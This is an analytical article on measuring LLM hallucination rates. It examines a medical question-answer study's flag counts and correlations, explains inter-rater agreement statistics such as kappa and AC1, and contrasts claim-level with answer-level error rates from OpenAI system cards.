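Reviewers saw each pair next to its source paragraph and scored its relevance to general practice from 1 to 5. They could also flag a pair as "dispute" for a factual error or "feedback" for a more obvious hallucination. A second reviewer independently checked 2,501 pairs, and two adjudicators settled conflicts. The other 3,042 pairs had only one reviewer, so any errors that person missed remained in the data.

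Colelough and colleagues chose a broad definition that covers irrelevant or nonsensical output as well as false statements. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a different test, which counts any content the source paragraph does not support, even if it is true.

By their count, 1,090 of the 5,543 pairs contained a hallucination. That is 19.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.6% to 20.7%. The count seems to come almost directly from the flags:

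| Format | Pairs | Feedback flags | Dispute flags | Flags per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 855 | 144 | 223 | 43 |
| Multiple choice | 904 | 181 | 108 | 32 |
| Short answer | 448 | 44 | 15 | 13 |
| Short inverse | 813 | 94 | 13 | 13 |
| True/false | 897 | 54 | 53 | 12 |
| Multi-hop | 814 | 57 | 34 | 11 |
| Multi-hop inverse | 812 | 67 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 5,543 | 641 | 461 | 20 |

The flags add up to 1,102, 12 more than the number of hallucinations. The paper does not explain the gap, but some pairs may have had two flags, or the adjudicators may have rejected a few. Either way, nearly every flag was counted as a hallucination, including the 641 feedback flags, which the table's caption describes as comments only. If some of those comments were about clumsy wording, the hallucination rate is too high. Counting only the disputes would give a rate of 8.3%.

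List and multiple-choice questions received 60% of the flags. These are the two formats in which the software replaced weak wrong options with more tempting ones. A tempting option can be correct, which spoils the question even if the model's answer is true. Such questions may explain part of the difference between formats, though the published counts do not show what the reviewers objected to.

The denominator is also a problem. In a separate calculation, Colelough and colleagues add the 1,102 flags to the 5,543 pairs for a total of 6,645, and describe 5,476 of these as fully relevant and uncontested. But if 5,476 of the 5,543 pairs were uncontested, most of the flagged pairs must lie outside the 5,543. The 2025 overview by Colelough and colleagues supports this, listing 5,118 verified pairs and another 1,062 flagged pairs held back for later review. If the flagged pairs are separate, the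 hallucination rate is 1,090 in 6,645, or 16.4%. This is well outside the published interval, which accounts only for sampling error.

The same ambiguity affects the study's most striking contrast, that 98.8% of pairs got the top relevance score although a fifth were hallucinated. If the flagged pairs are among the 5,543, at least 1,023 hallucinated pairs got the top score. If they are not, the 98.8% mostly covers pairs that nobody had objected to. The reviewers scored relevance to a general practitioner, but Colelough and colleagues call this score "plausibility" and take it to mean that nearly all the content would look convincing to a non-expert. A false statement about a common drug can be highly relevant without being convincing.

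### Eight anonymous answers to each question

In the second experiment, models answered the questions without seeing the textbook paragraphs. A program first scored 25 systems. It could mark true/false and multiple-choice answers exactly, but it scored open-ended answers by how similar their wording and meaning were to the reference answer. Colelough and colleagues say in the overview that these similarity scores could not separate the best answers from mediocre ones, so they had people compare the leading systems on the four open-ended formats.

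With the reference answer in view, reviewers submitted 2,685 rankings of eight anonymous outputs, along with 21,480 labels of Good, Okay or Bad.

The 2026 paper calls these reviewers clinicians, and once "practising clinicians". The 2025 overview's abstract calls them a physician panel, but its description of the method says they were paid medical students. The project later invited accredited medical schools and hospitals to contribute, so some doctors may have joined. Medical students can probably tell whether an answer matches a textbook, but they have less experience judging whether it would help a doctor with a patient.

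Colelough and colleagues name six of the eight models and describe them as the open models that scored highest. The leaderboard in the 2025 overview shows a slightly different picture:

| Model | Place among 25 systems | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.541 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.530 |
| Phi-4 | 3 | 0.528 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 0.524 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 9 | 0.482 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10 | 0.477 |

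Three open models that scored higher than Falcon and Qwen are missing from the ranking, and neither paper explains why. Llama 3.3 70B may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions and reference answers. Reviewers then removed the flagged question-answer pairs, which eliminated many of Llama's own mistakes.

The 2026 paper calls the remaining two entries "internal" models and does not name them. The 2025 overview lists the same six models alongside the reference answer, which was shuffled in with the rest, and a system from an outside team, Preceptor AI. If both papers describe the same exercise, one of the eight "models" was the reference answer.

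It is also unclear which Preceptor AI system the reviewers ranked. Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues (2025), in *VeReaFine*, describe a system in which a small model drafts an answer from retrieved medical texts and a second model checks each claim against them. But the team submitted three systems, and this one placed 22nd. The team's best entry, a larger medical model without retrieval, placed sixth. According to the overview, reviewers ranked the team's best submission, which suggests that they ranked the larger model.

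### What a correlation of −0.71 looks like

Colelough and colleagues compared the eight models' hallucination rates with their mean usefulness, the average label when Bad is 0, Okay is 1 and Good is 2. Models with lower hallucination rates tended to be rated more useful (Spearman's ρ = −0.71, or 0.71 if both lists are ranked from best to worst).

An invented pair of rankings with exactly this level of agreement would be:

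| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by fewest errors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank by usefulness | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The model that clinicians ranked most useful made the second-fewest errors, so it would be a good choice for a hospital. But the model with the fewest errors ranked fourth for usefulness. The rankings by usefulness and by error count agree on the order of 22 of the 28 pairs of models.

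The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If usefulness had nothing to do with errors, about 5.8% of the 40,320 possible orders of the eight models would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction. Colelough and colleagues call the result preliminary because eight models leave a wide confidence interval around the correlation.

On inverse questions the correlation was −0.78. The researchers conclude that reviewers penalized errors more heavily on these questions, but the difference is too small to show that. In the invented example, swapping the third and fourth most useful models would alone raise the agreement from 0.71 to 0.79.

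### The same labels may be on both sides

The more serious problem is that the paper doesn't make clear where the hallucination rates came from. In Experiment 2, the described procedure has reviewers rank the outputs and label them Good, Okay or Bad. It doesn't include marking false claims, although the introduction says reviewers labelled unsupported ones. Colelough and colleagues say they derived each model's rate from counts of errors and severity, together with the reviewers' rankings and labels. But the table they cite for those counts contains only the number of rankings and labels and how well reviewers agreed. They also describe the labels as measuring severity in one passage and usefulness in another.

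So the hallucination rate and the usefulness score probably share some of the same data. In that case they would tend to correlate even if nobody had checked a single fact. Take three more invented models, each with 100 labelled answers:

| Model | Good | Okay | Bad | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 20 | 10 | 1.60 |
| Y | 60 | 35 | 5 | 1.55 |
| Z | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.30 |

If the error rate were the share of Bad answers, its correlation with mean usefulness would be −0.5 simply because each Bad label raises the error rate and lowers mean usefulness. The real error rates must involve more than Bad labels, since the paper reports a hallucination rate of 9.3% but only 4.1% Bad answers for a 70B model (one with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it). It gives no formula for working out how much the two measures overlap.

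Even with a separate error count, the same reviewers would have judged both errors and usefulness against the same reference answer. If that answer was wrong or incomplete, a correct output could lose marks on both. A cleaner test would have one group mark false claims and another judge usefulness. As a partial check with the existing data, the researchers could take the error rate from one reviewer's labels and usefulness from the other's wherever two people reviewed a question. This would stop one person's mood or mistakes from affecting both measures, but a faulty reference answer still could.

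### One unusual entry could change the result

With so few models, a single entry can greatly affect the result. If the answer key was one of the eight and came first on both lists, as expected, removing it would leave seven real models. The agreement between the two rankings would then fall from 0.71 to 0.57, and the p-value would rise to about 0.2.

A very weak model could have the same effect from the other end, and the paper mentions one. Colelough and colleagues report that hallucinations fell from 27.1% for a 1B model to 9.3% for a 70B one, and Bad labels from 15.4% to 4.1%. But none of the six models they name is close to that small. A 1B Llama model came 21st in the automatic scoring, so it should not have reached the reviewers. One of the two unnamed models could be that small, but the paper says both scored highly. Until the source of the 27.1% is clear, the figure is poor evidence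 that larger models hallucinate less, and it leaves some doubt about which eight models are in the correlation.

Choosing mostly strong models would have had the opposite effect. The six named models score between 0.477 and 0.541, while the full leaderboard goes down to 0.167. When scores are this close, small measurement errors can easily change the models' order, which usually weakens a correlation. A wider range of models might have produced a stronger correlation, but one less relevant to a hospital, which is more likely to choose between several good models than between a good one and a very weak one.

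The reviewers' rankings also suggest that the models were hard to tell apart. When two people ranked the same eight outputs, the average Kendall's τ between them was 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the format, so they put any two outputs in the same order only 53% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking task itself may explain some of this disagreement, because it forces reviewers to put one answer above another even when there is no good reason to, such as when five of the eight say the same correct thing.

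Averaging over many questions can still bring out real differences between models. The five most active reviewers each produced an overall order close to that of the whole group, with τ above 0.82. Their own rankings are part of the group's, which raises the figure somewhat, but it is hard to get so close by luck. The order of the models by reviewers' preference is thus more trustworthy than any single ranking, though models next to each other may be nearly tied. (The agreement statistics elsewhere in the study contradict one another.)

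The preference ranking is probably the most solid part of Experiment 2. The correlation is in the expected direction, and nothing in the study suggests that reviewers preferred models that made more errors. But the correlation can't show that an independent count of errors would rank the models the same way. It is reasonable to conclude from Experiment 1 that medically trained reviewers objected to between a sixth and a fifth of the pairs Llama wrote.

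Some individual examples are also more informative than the averages. Colelough and colleagues report that, when asked for all the contraindications to metformin, six of the eight models left out real ones or added unsupported ones. They do not say how many models made each mistake, though the two carry different risks for a patient.

### About a minute per answer

Colelough and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.68 per item for the first experiment. At $20 an hour, that pays for 2.05 minutes, the average time they report for a judgement. Their estimate of $2.65 per item for the second pays for about eight minutes, in which a reviewer read, ranked and labelled eight answers. That is about a minute, or 33 cents, per answer. If each price covers one reading or ranking, the 8,044 readings in the first experiment cost about $5,500 and the 2,685 rankings in the second about $7,100. Checking the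 pairs cost more than ten times as much as generating them.

The specialists in *ExpertQA* spent almost 14 minutes on each answer, labelling every sentence and checking its citations. A minute is enough to decide whether a short answer is Good, Okay or Bad, but probably not to find every false claim in a long one. Colelough and colleagues also cite an earlier dataset, RealMedQA, in which each question and answer went through three rounds of expert review at about $9 per pair. Clinicians there accepted 19% of 1,200 generated pairs, compared with roughly 80% in the Library of Medicine study. The RealMedQA reviewers also judged whether a clinician might plausibly ask the question, so the gap does not mean that the cheaper review missed most of the errors.

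## How far experts agree on what is an error

Colelough and colleagues had two people independently score 2,501 question-answer pairs for relevance, and report agreement of 0.94 on one statistic and 0.015 on another. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The results differ because the two statistics handle chance differently. This matters for most expert error counts because reviewers usually label few items as errors.

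### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two reviewers give the same label. It can be high by luck. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of claims at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Many other measures therefore have the form

(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. Nobody can observe A_e directly. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, it depends on a model of how reviewers would hand out labels by chance, and different coefficients use different models.

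Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers and calculates the agreement expected by chance, A_e, from how often each one marks errors. If one marks 10% of claims as errors and the other marks 20%, A_e is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. If they agree on 87% of the claims, kappa is (0.87 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.5. Fleiss' kappa also works for larger panels. It pools all the reviewers' labels and adds up the squares of each label's share to get A_e.

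Weighted kappa suits ordered grades because it gives partial credit for near misses. With the quadratic weights that *PrivDev* (2026) sets out, two grades *k* and *l* earn a credit of

w = 1 − ((k − l) / (highest grade − lowest grade))²

With quadratic weights on a scale from 1 to 5, two experts who rate an answer 4 and 5 get 15/16 of full credit for agreement, while two who rate it 1 and 5 get none. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when experts often disagree slightly.

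Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of reviewers, ordered or unordered labels, and items that some reviewers skipped. For yes/no labels on many items, it almost equals Fleiss' kappa.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement by assuming that reviewers guess only on hard items, and that a lopsided spread of labels is a sign that few items were hard. With two labels, chance agreement (A_e) is 2p(1 − p), where *p* is the pooled share of one of them. If 10% of labels mark errors, chance agreement is 0.18 under AC1 and 0.82 under Fleiss' kappa.

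Researchers often describe agreement scores in words, but they don't always use the same word for the same score. A kappa of 0.7 is "substantial" on the scale many medical studies use, while *AdversaBench* (2026) calls it "moderate".

### When almost every label is the same

The reviewers at the National Library of Medicine scored relevance from 1 to 5, and nearly every score was a 5. They disagreed on 72 of the 2,501 pairs, so their raw agreement was 97.1%. Suppose every disagreement was between a 5 and a lower score, and no pair got a low score from both reviewers. Of the 5,002 scores, 72 (1.44%) were then below 5. Treating all the lower scores as one label gives:

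| | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.9712 | 0.9712 |
| Chance agreement | 0.9856² + 0.0144² = 0.9716 | 2 × 0.9856 × 0.0144 = 0.0284 |
| Coefficient | −0.01 | 0.97 |

Kappa is slightly negative because the reviewers agreed slightly less than two people would if they gave out 5s at random just as often. Weighting kappa would barely change it, since weighting scales the observed and expected disagreement by almost the same factor.

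The published Fleiss values fit this calculation. They lie between −0.015 and −0.009 for six of the seven question formats. List questions reach 0.172, probably because both reviewers gave low scores to a few of the same items, and this one format raises the average to 0.015.

The 0.94 is harder to explain, because a weighted kappa on the pooled scores could not be close to that if the Fleiss values are right. Colelough and colleagues describe the figure as a mean of pairwise weighted kappas, and their table counts 2,501 "rater-pairs", one for each item. The paper doesn't give the calculation, but they may have averaged kappas from very small batches of scores. When two reviewers give every item in a batch a 5, kappa is zero divided by zero, and a program that records this as perfect agreement would produce a high average.

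The same table includes validity, which reviewers also judged for true/false questions. They disagreed on 27 of 367 pairs. Their raw agreement was 93%, lower than for relevance, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.84. Together, these figures imply that the labels were split fairly evenly, roughly 36% to 64%.

*AdversaBench* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) with describing this paradox of high agreement and low kappa. It appears in many kinds of review. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items but had a kappa of zero. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and their answers gave a kappa of 0.41 but an AC1 of 0.85.

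It is tempting to conclude that kappa is broken and AC1 is the remedy. But *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the question and does not repair the answer. An invented example shows why this matters for error counts. Two reviewers check 1,000 claims, and each marks 50 as errors:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
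| Both mark an error | 30 | 3 |
| Only one marks an error | 40 | 94 |
| Neither marks an error | 930 | 903 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In the second case, the reviewers agree on three errors, about as many as if each had picked 50 claims at random. Kappa is therefore near zero, but AC1 is still high. Each reviewer would report an error rate of 5% in both cases, so matching error rates don't show that reviewers found the same errors.

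The near-zero kappa for relevance also means that, in most formats, the reviewers almost never marked the same item as less relevant. They gave so few low scores that it is unclear whether they would recognise an irrelevant question.

A paper should report the full count of label combinations, including which reviewer gave which label, because readers can calculate every coefficient from it. The most useful single number for an error count is the share of one reviewer's errors that the other also marked, which was 60% in the first case and 6% in the second. If a paper gives only a coefficient, it should at least say which one, whether it pools the items or averages over pairs of reviewers, and how common each label was. Reporting both kappa and AC1 also helps. *CrossHallu* (2026) compared a model's hallucination labels with a human expert's, and both coefficients were 0.82, so an uneven mix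 of labels cannot explain the result.

### Short answers with a fixed reference

Reviewers agree best when they compare a short answer with one already verified. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of Arabic questions with labelled answers. For the first, two annotators compared answers from 17 models with verified reference answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. The researchers had selected questions that tend to trigger hallucinations, so errors were probably common enough for kappa to be reliable.

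One sample question asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. According to the reference answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. A model replied "In the year 1945", and the label is "hallucinated", presumably because the model accepted the wrong university. A reviewer without the reference might have looked up the year, found it was right, and marked the answer correct.

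In the second set, specialists in Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography verified the reference answers, and two trained research assistants did the review. The assistants' kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the detailed type. Agreement fell as the labels became finer, even with the same reference. Much of the expert judgement goes into writing the reference. Reviewers who rely on it can agree even if it is wrong, so a high kappa is little evidence of whether the experts would have agreed on the reference.

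Annotators can disagree even when they have a reference or source to check against. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 for short answers that annotators checked first against a reference and then, if necessary, against outside sources. For legal answers about particular places, *Place Matters* (2025) reports 0.66 on 201 items. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Fleiss' kappa was only 0.46, although the annotators were judging whether answers were faithful to a source. The researchers had chosen answers whose wording differed most from a human-written one, which makes quick comparison harder.

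### Why experts disagree about open questions

Agreement is lower when experts have to interpret both the claim and the evidence. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked five clinical experts to judge health claims from Reddit. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge claims from AI answers about politics and current events. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues, 2026) asked two doctors to compare claims from AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question.

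| Study | Labels | Claims | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Six, from "supports" to "refutes", including "no relevant abstracts" | 5 in the final round | Kappa 0.12 |
| Wilde and colleagues | True or false | About 200, then about 300 new ones | Alpha 0.47, then 0.39 |
| Jung and colleagues | Supported, not supported or contradicted | 129 | Kappa 0.52 |

The coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different labels, which were not equally common. The first, from Joseph and colleagues, also needs careful interpretation. For each claim, they gave all the experts the same ten abstracts of randomised trials. Over three rounds, they held four hours of meetings with the experts to discuss disagreements and revise the instructions. In the last round, 20 of the 25 verdicts were still "no relevant abstracts", and all five experts gave that verdict on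 three of the five claims.

With one label that common, the experts would agree at least 64% of the time by chance. If the published figure of 0.12 is a Fleiss' kappa, their raw agreement was around 70%. That is higher than a reader might expect from such a low kappa, but they mostly agreed that there was no relevant evidence. On the other two claims, only half the verdicts were that there was no relevant evidence. When the experts put the evidence aside and gave their own clinical opinion, kappa was −0.18, though five claims are far too few to conclude that they agreed less often than expected by chance.

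Experts disagreed partly because suitable evidence often did not exist. One Reddit user wondered whether grapefruit interferes with two epilepsy drugs, and no trial had tested that combination. Other claims concerned treatments that would be unethical to test or that nobody had a reason to study. The experts agreed fairly well on whether a trial tested the right treatment (kappa 0.71), less well on whether it had the right patients (0.42), and poorly on whether it measured the right outcome (0.20). They agreed least on a trial's overall relevance (0.16). An expert who accepts a trial on similar patients can reach a verdict on a claim for which a stricter colleague finds no usable evidence.

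Vague wording caused more disagreement. A person with ADHD wrote that herbs can help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others skipping periods. The post also assumed that the menstrual cycle affects how well ADHD medication works. The experts considered this wrong but disagreed about whether a false assumption should count against the claim. AI answers can contain similarly vague claims, and splitting an answer into atomic claims can make them vaguer by removing the surrounding sentences.

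Even when a claim is clear, experts can disagree about how much support it needs. Wilde and colleagues recorded their experts' reasoning and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two fact-checkers can read the same speeches and disagree about whether they add up to "most". The experts also searched for evidence themselves, so they could reach different verdicts because they had found different sources.

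Jung and colleagues give an example in which the two doctors read the same text but disagreed. The claim was that physical rehabilitation on top of the usual amount may benefit people after a stroke. The text said that higher doses of therapy generally improve movement in the later phases of recovery. One doctor accepted this as support because the claim was only that rehabilitation "may" help. The other marked the claim as unsupported because the text didn't describe therapy on top of usual care. The final labels for claims from AI conclusions were spread fairly evenly (54 supported, 56 not supported and 19 contradicted), and AC1 was 0.55, close to kappa. So the moderate agreement in this study reflects real disagreement, not the effect of a rare label.

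The rules for doubtful cases also differ between studies. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. Jung and colleagues classed claims that the source doesn't address as "not supported". The invented claim that taking metformin at breakfast leads to more weight loss would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Jung and colleagues' instructions could also cause some confusion, since a claim that goes beyond its source counts as "contradicted" but could easily look "not supported".

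Finally, experts can agree that a claim is inaccurate but disagree about how much that matters. Another Reddit user had read that pineapple juice helps with inflamed sinuses. Joseph and colleagues consider this technically false if it means that the juice works within a few days. One doctor might call it a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help a little, more slowly, while another might call it a serious falsehood because it could keep someone from better treatment. Any scale that includes "partially refutes" and "refutes" forces experts to mix a judgement about truth with one about consequences. Asking about each separately would show which judgement they disagree about.

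### Noise or legitimate difference

Some disagreement is plainly error. An expert can overlook a sentence, misread a number or get tired after two hours of checking. If that were the main cause, clearer instructions and practice should help. In Jung and colleagues' study, the two doctors discussed their first batch, refined the instructions and then labelled new claims. In one task they checked claims from AI conclusions against a review, and in the other they checked whether an AI conclusion covered the claims in the review:

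| Task | Agreement in first round | Agreement in second round |
|---|---|---|
| AI claims against the review | 64% (kappa 0.42) | 72% (kappa 0.57) |
| Review claims against the AI conclusion | 78% (kappa 0.55) | 86% (kappa 0.68) |

The first task had only 50 claims in the first round and 79 in the second, so chance could easily account for the rise of eight percentage points. The new claims may also have been easier. The second task has the same problem. Joseph and colleagues' experts still agreed poorly after three rounds, so discussion doesn't always produce agreement.

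Other evidence suggests that the disagreement comes partly from the claims themselves, not only from careless reviewers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined texts that three people had labelled. Models disagreed with one person's label much more often when the other two people had disagreed, and the models also disagreed more among themselves on those texts. If people's disagreements were only random slips, we would not expect models to disagree more on the same texts. The experts in Joseph and colleagues' study also often accepted each other's written explanations as valid but kept different labels.

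Expertise can change a judgement. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied long AI reports that answered research questions in computer science. In the main exercise, two experts ranked the same reports and agreed on 55% of the pairwise comparisons. Cases where one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner counted as disagreements. The researchers say that agreement rises to 82.9% if these cases get half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most. They may have given full credit, which would mean that the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons.

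In another exercise, experts judged reports on questions close to their field and then on questions they had written about their own research. An automatic judge matched the experts' overall preferences in 65% of comparisons on the nearby topics and 57% on their own. When the experts saw the automatic judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about relevance, they switched to its view more often on nearby topics and called the difference subjective more often on their own.

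Hwang and colleagues conclude that such differences often reflect distinct ideas of quality rather than random noise. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another's depended heavily on whether the citations supported the claims. The conclusion is convincing for preferences, which can reasonably differ between experts. The effect of deeper expertise is less certain, because the comparisons involved different questions, one different system and only 60 to 75 pairs of reports. The conclusion also applies less to factual errors, because if two experts disagree about a fact, such as the year someone graduated, at least one of them is wrong.

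The most direct way to tell inconsistent labeling from different standards would be to have each expert label the same claims again a few weeks later. An expert who changes many labels is inconsistent, while two experts who each repeat their own labels but disagree with each other have different standards. None of the three studies of open questions describes such a test. The reasons their experts gave still suggest that much of the disagreement is about standards, though some of it arises only because an expert missed an error.

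If a strict expert and a lenient one both review every model, the strict one will report more errors for all of them, but the models' ranking may stay the same. If each expert reviews different models, the model with the strict expert will look worse than it should. Even with shared reviewers, strictness can favour a style of writing. The doctor who accepted the stroke claim because of the word "may" would mark fewer errors in a model that hedges, while the other doctor might not. Reviewers' random mistakes also weaken any correlation between error rates and rankings.

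### What adjudication settles and hides

Most studies end up with one label per claim. In Jung and colleagues' study, a third doctor settled the remaining disagreements. Wilde and colleagues passed disputed claims to senior experts, and Alansari and colleagues sent unclear cases in their second set to the specialist for that subject. Reviewing disputed claims again catches mistakes that one reviewer missed and gives researchers a single set of labels to count. It can also improve the rules. When Wilde and colleagues refined their instructions for classifying news sources, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Their experts reached 0.72 in a final test on whether an answer was politically neutral, which sounds more subjective than whether a claim is true. However, the experts had a detailed flowchart for neutrality, while the rule for truth left more to their judgement.

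The drawback is that the final labels for disputed claims look as certain as those the doctors agreed on. The two doctors initially disagreed on about 40 of the 129 claims from AI conclusions, so up to a third of the labels may have depended on the third doctor's standard. An equally knowledgeable third doctor with a stricter idea of support could have produced a different error rate. In the invented review of 1,000 claims, the first pair of reviewers agreed on 30 errors and disputed 40 more claims, so the final error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, depending on the adjudicator. The second pair agreed on 3 errors and disputed 94 claims, so their rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 9.7%.

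Adjudicators also usually see only the disputed claims, so nobody rechecks an error that both reviewers miss. Checking a random sample of the claims the reviewers agreed on would show how often this happens.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators settled disputes between models and human annotators about AI-written summaries. The adjudicators often disagreed with one another, partly because they had different ideas of what a hallucination is. Seeing a model's reasons could also sway their decisions. An adjudicator who reads a fluent explanation from one side may judge the explanation as much as the claim, so it is safer to decide before reading either side's reasons.

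Researchers can avoid much of this by publishing the original labels with the final ones. Anyone can then count errors twice, once using every claim that either reviewer marked and once using only those that both marked. If the models stay in the same order, the disagreement doesn't affect the ranking. In Gomez and colleagues' study of an AI laboratory agent, the two experts' grades passed a similar test.

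Studies that can afford a panel of experts can also average their grades. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.57, while the reliability of the panel's average was 0.80. Averaging also keeps information that adjudication discards, because a claim that two of three experts reject gets a different score from one that all three reject. But if all the experts share a lenient standard, averaging makes the result more stable without making it stricter.

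## Error rates per claim and per answer

Even if reviewers agreed on every label, two models could swap ranks depending on whether researchers count wrong claims or faulty answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, gives a real example. OpenAI had four models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available, and published both error rates. The models are old now, but the figures are still useful because both rates describe the same answers.

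### o3 and GPT-4o change places

The claim-level rate in this test is the share of factual claims with a minor or major error. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one major error. OpenAI charted these results:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
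| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two GPT-5 models come first and second either way. But o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o by claims and slightly worse by answers.

Answer length helps explain this. An average o3 answer has 7.7 correct claims. If 12.7% of o3's claims are wrong, that answer has about 8.8 claims in total (7.7 / 0.873), of which 1.12 are wrong. The same calculation gives GPT-4o 7.8 claims per answer, of which 1.01 are wrong. A claim from o3 is slightly less likely to be wrong, but o3 makes more claims per answer, so its answers contain more errors on average.

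The reversal is small enough to be due to chance, and OpenAI does not give a sample size with these figures. Ruling out chance for a gap of 1.4 percentage points between answer-level rates near 21% would take roughly 6,500 answers per model, or fewer if both models answered the same prompts. The 0.2-point gap between the claim-level rates would take more than 200,000 claims per model, and more still because claims from the same answer are not independent. It is safest to treat the two models as tied on claims. The choice between counting claims and counting answers matters most when models are this close, and the larger gaps in the table appear under both counts.

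A language model with web access extracted the claims and marked the errors, rather than a panel of experts. To validate the model, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people. OpenAI does not describe these people's training. Disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with error rates of 5% to 13%, so the labels are too uncertain to rank models as close as o3 and GPT-4o.

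### Why 13% of claims does not mean 70% of answers

There is a simple formula for how the two rates would be related if errors were independent. Suppose each claim is wrong with probability *p*, whatever happens elsewhere in the answer. A claim is then right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *m* claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The probability of at least one error is therefore

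1 − (1 − p)^m

Under the formula, the answer-level rate rises steeply with the number of claims in an answer. With a claim-level rate of 10%, an answer with one claim has a 10% chance of containing an error. The chance rises to 41% for five claims, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

Applied to OpenAI's four models, the formula gives:

| Model | Claims per answer | Predicted answers with any error | Reported answers with a major error |
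|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The predicted order is right, including o3's place behind GPT-4o, but the predicted rates are three to six times too high.

One reason is that errors cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, career and date of death wrong in a single answer, while its answers about famous people contain no errors. As an invented example, suppose o3 gets 2% of claims wrong on the easiest 80% of prompts and 55.5% wrong on the rest. The overall claim-level error rate is still 12.7%, but only about 33% of answers contain an error, rather than 70%.

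The other reason is that OpenAI's answer-level rate excludes minor errors. If two-thirds of the faulty answers in that invented example contained a major error, the rate would be 22%, the same as the published rate.

OpenAI does not publish enough to separate the two effects for o3. If its errors were independent, about 22% of them would have to be major to produce the reported rate. If all of them were major, each faulty answer would have to contain five on average. For gpt-5-thinking, clustering alone is a poor explanation. The model makes about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, and if they were all in the 4.8 answers with a major error, each of those answers would contain about seven. An average answer has 7.5 claims, so nearly everything in the faulty answers would have to be false unless they were unusually long. Many of its errors must be minor ones in answers that count as clean in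 the answer-level rate.

Measured progress also depends on which rate is used. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's share of wrong claims is 65% lower than o3's, and that it gives 78% fewer answers with a major error. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions are 26% and 44%. If errors were independent and equally severe, the answer-level rate would have fallen less than the claim-level rate, by about 58% rather than 78% for gpt-5-thinking. The larger drop suggests that major errors fell faster than minor ones, or that the remaining errors are more concentrated in a few answers. Either change would be good for users, but a single percentage would not show it.

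### Later OpenAI measurements

OpenAI kept both rates in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which it published for GPT-5.2 that December. It again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and a language model as the grader. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, among them finance and tax, law and regulation, and current events. The news site Aigazine gives these overall figures:

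| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
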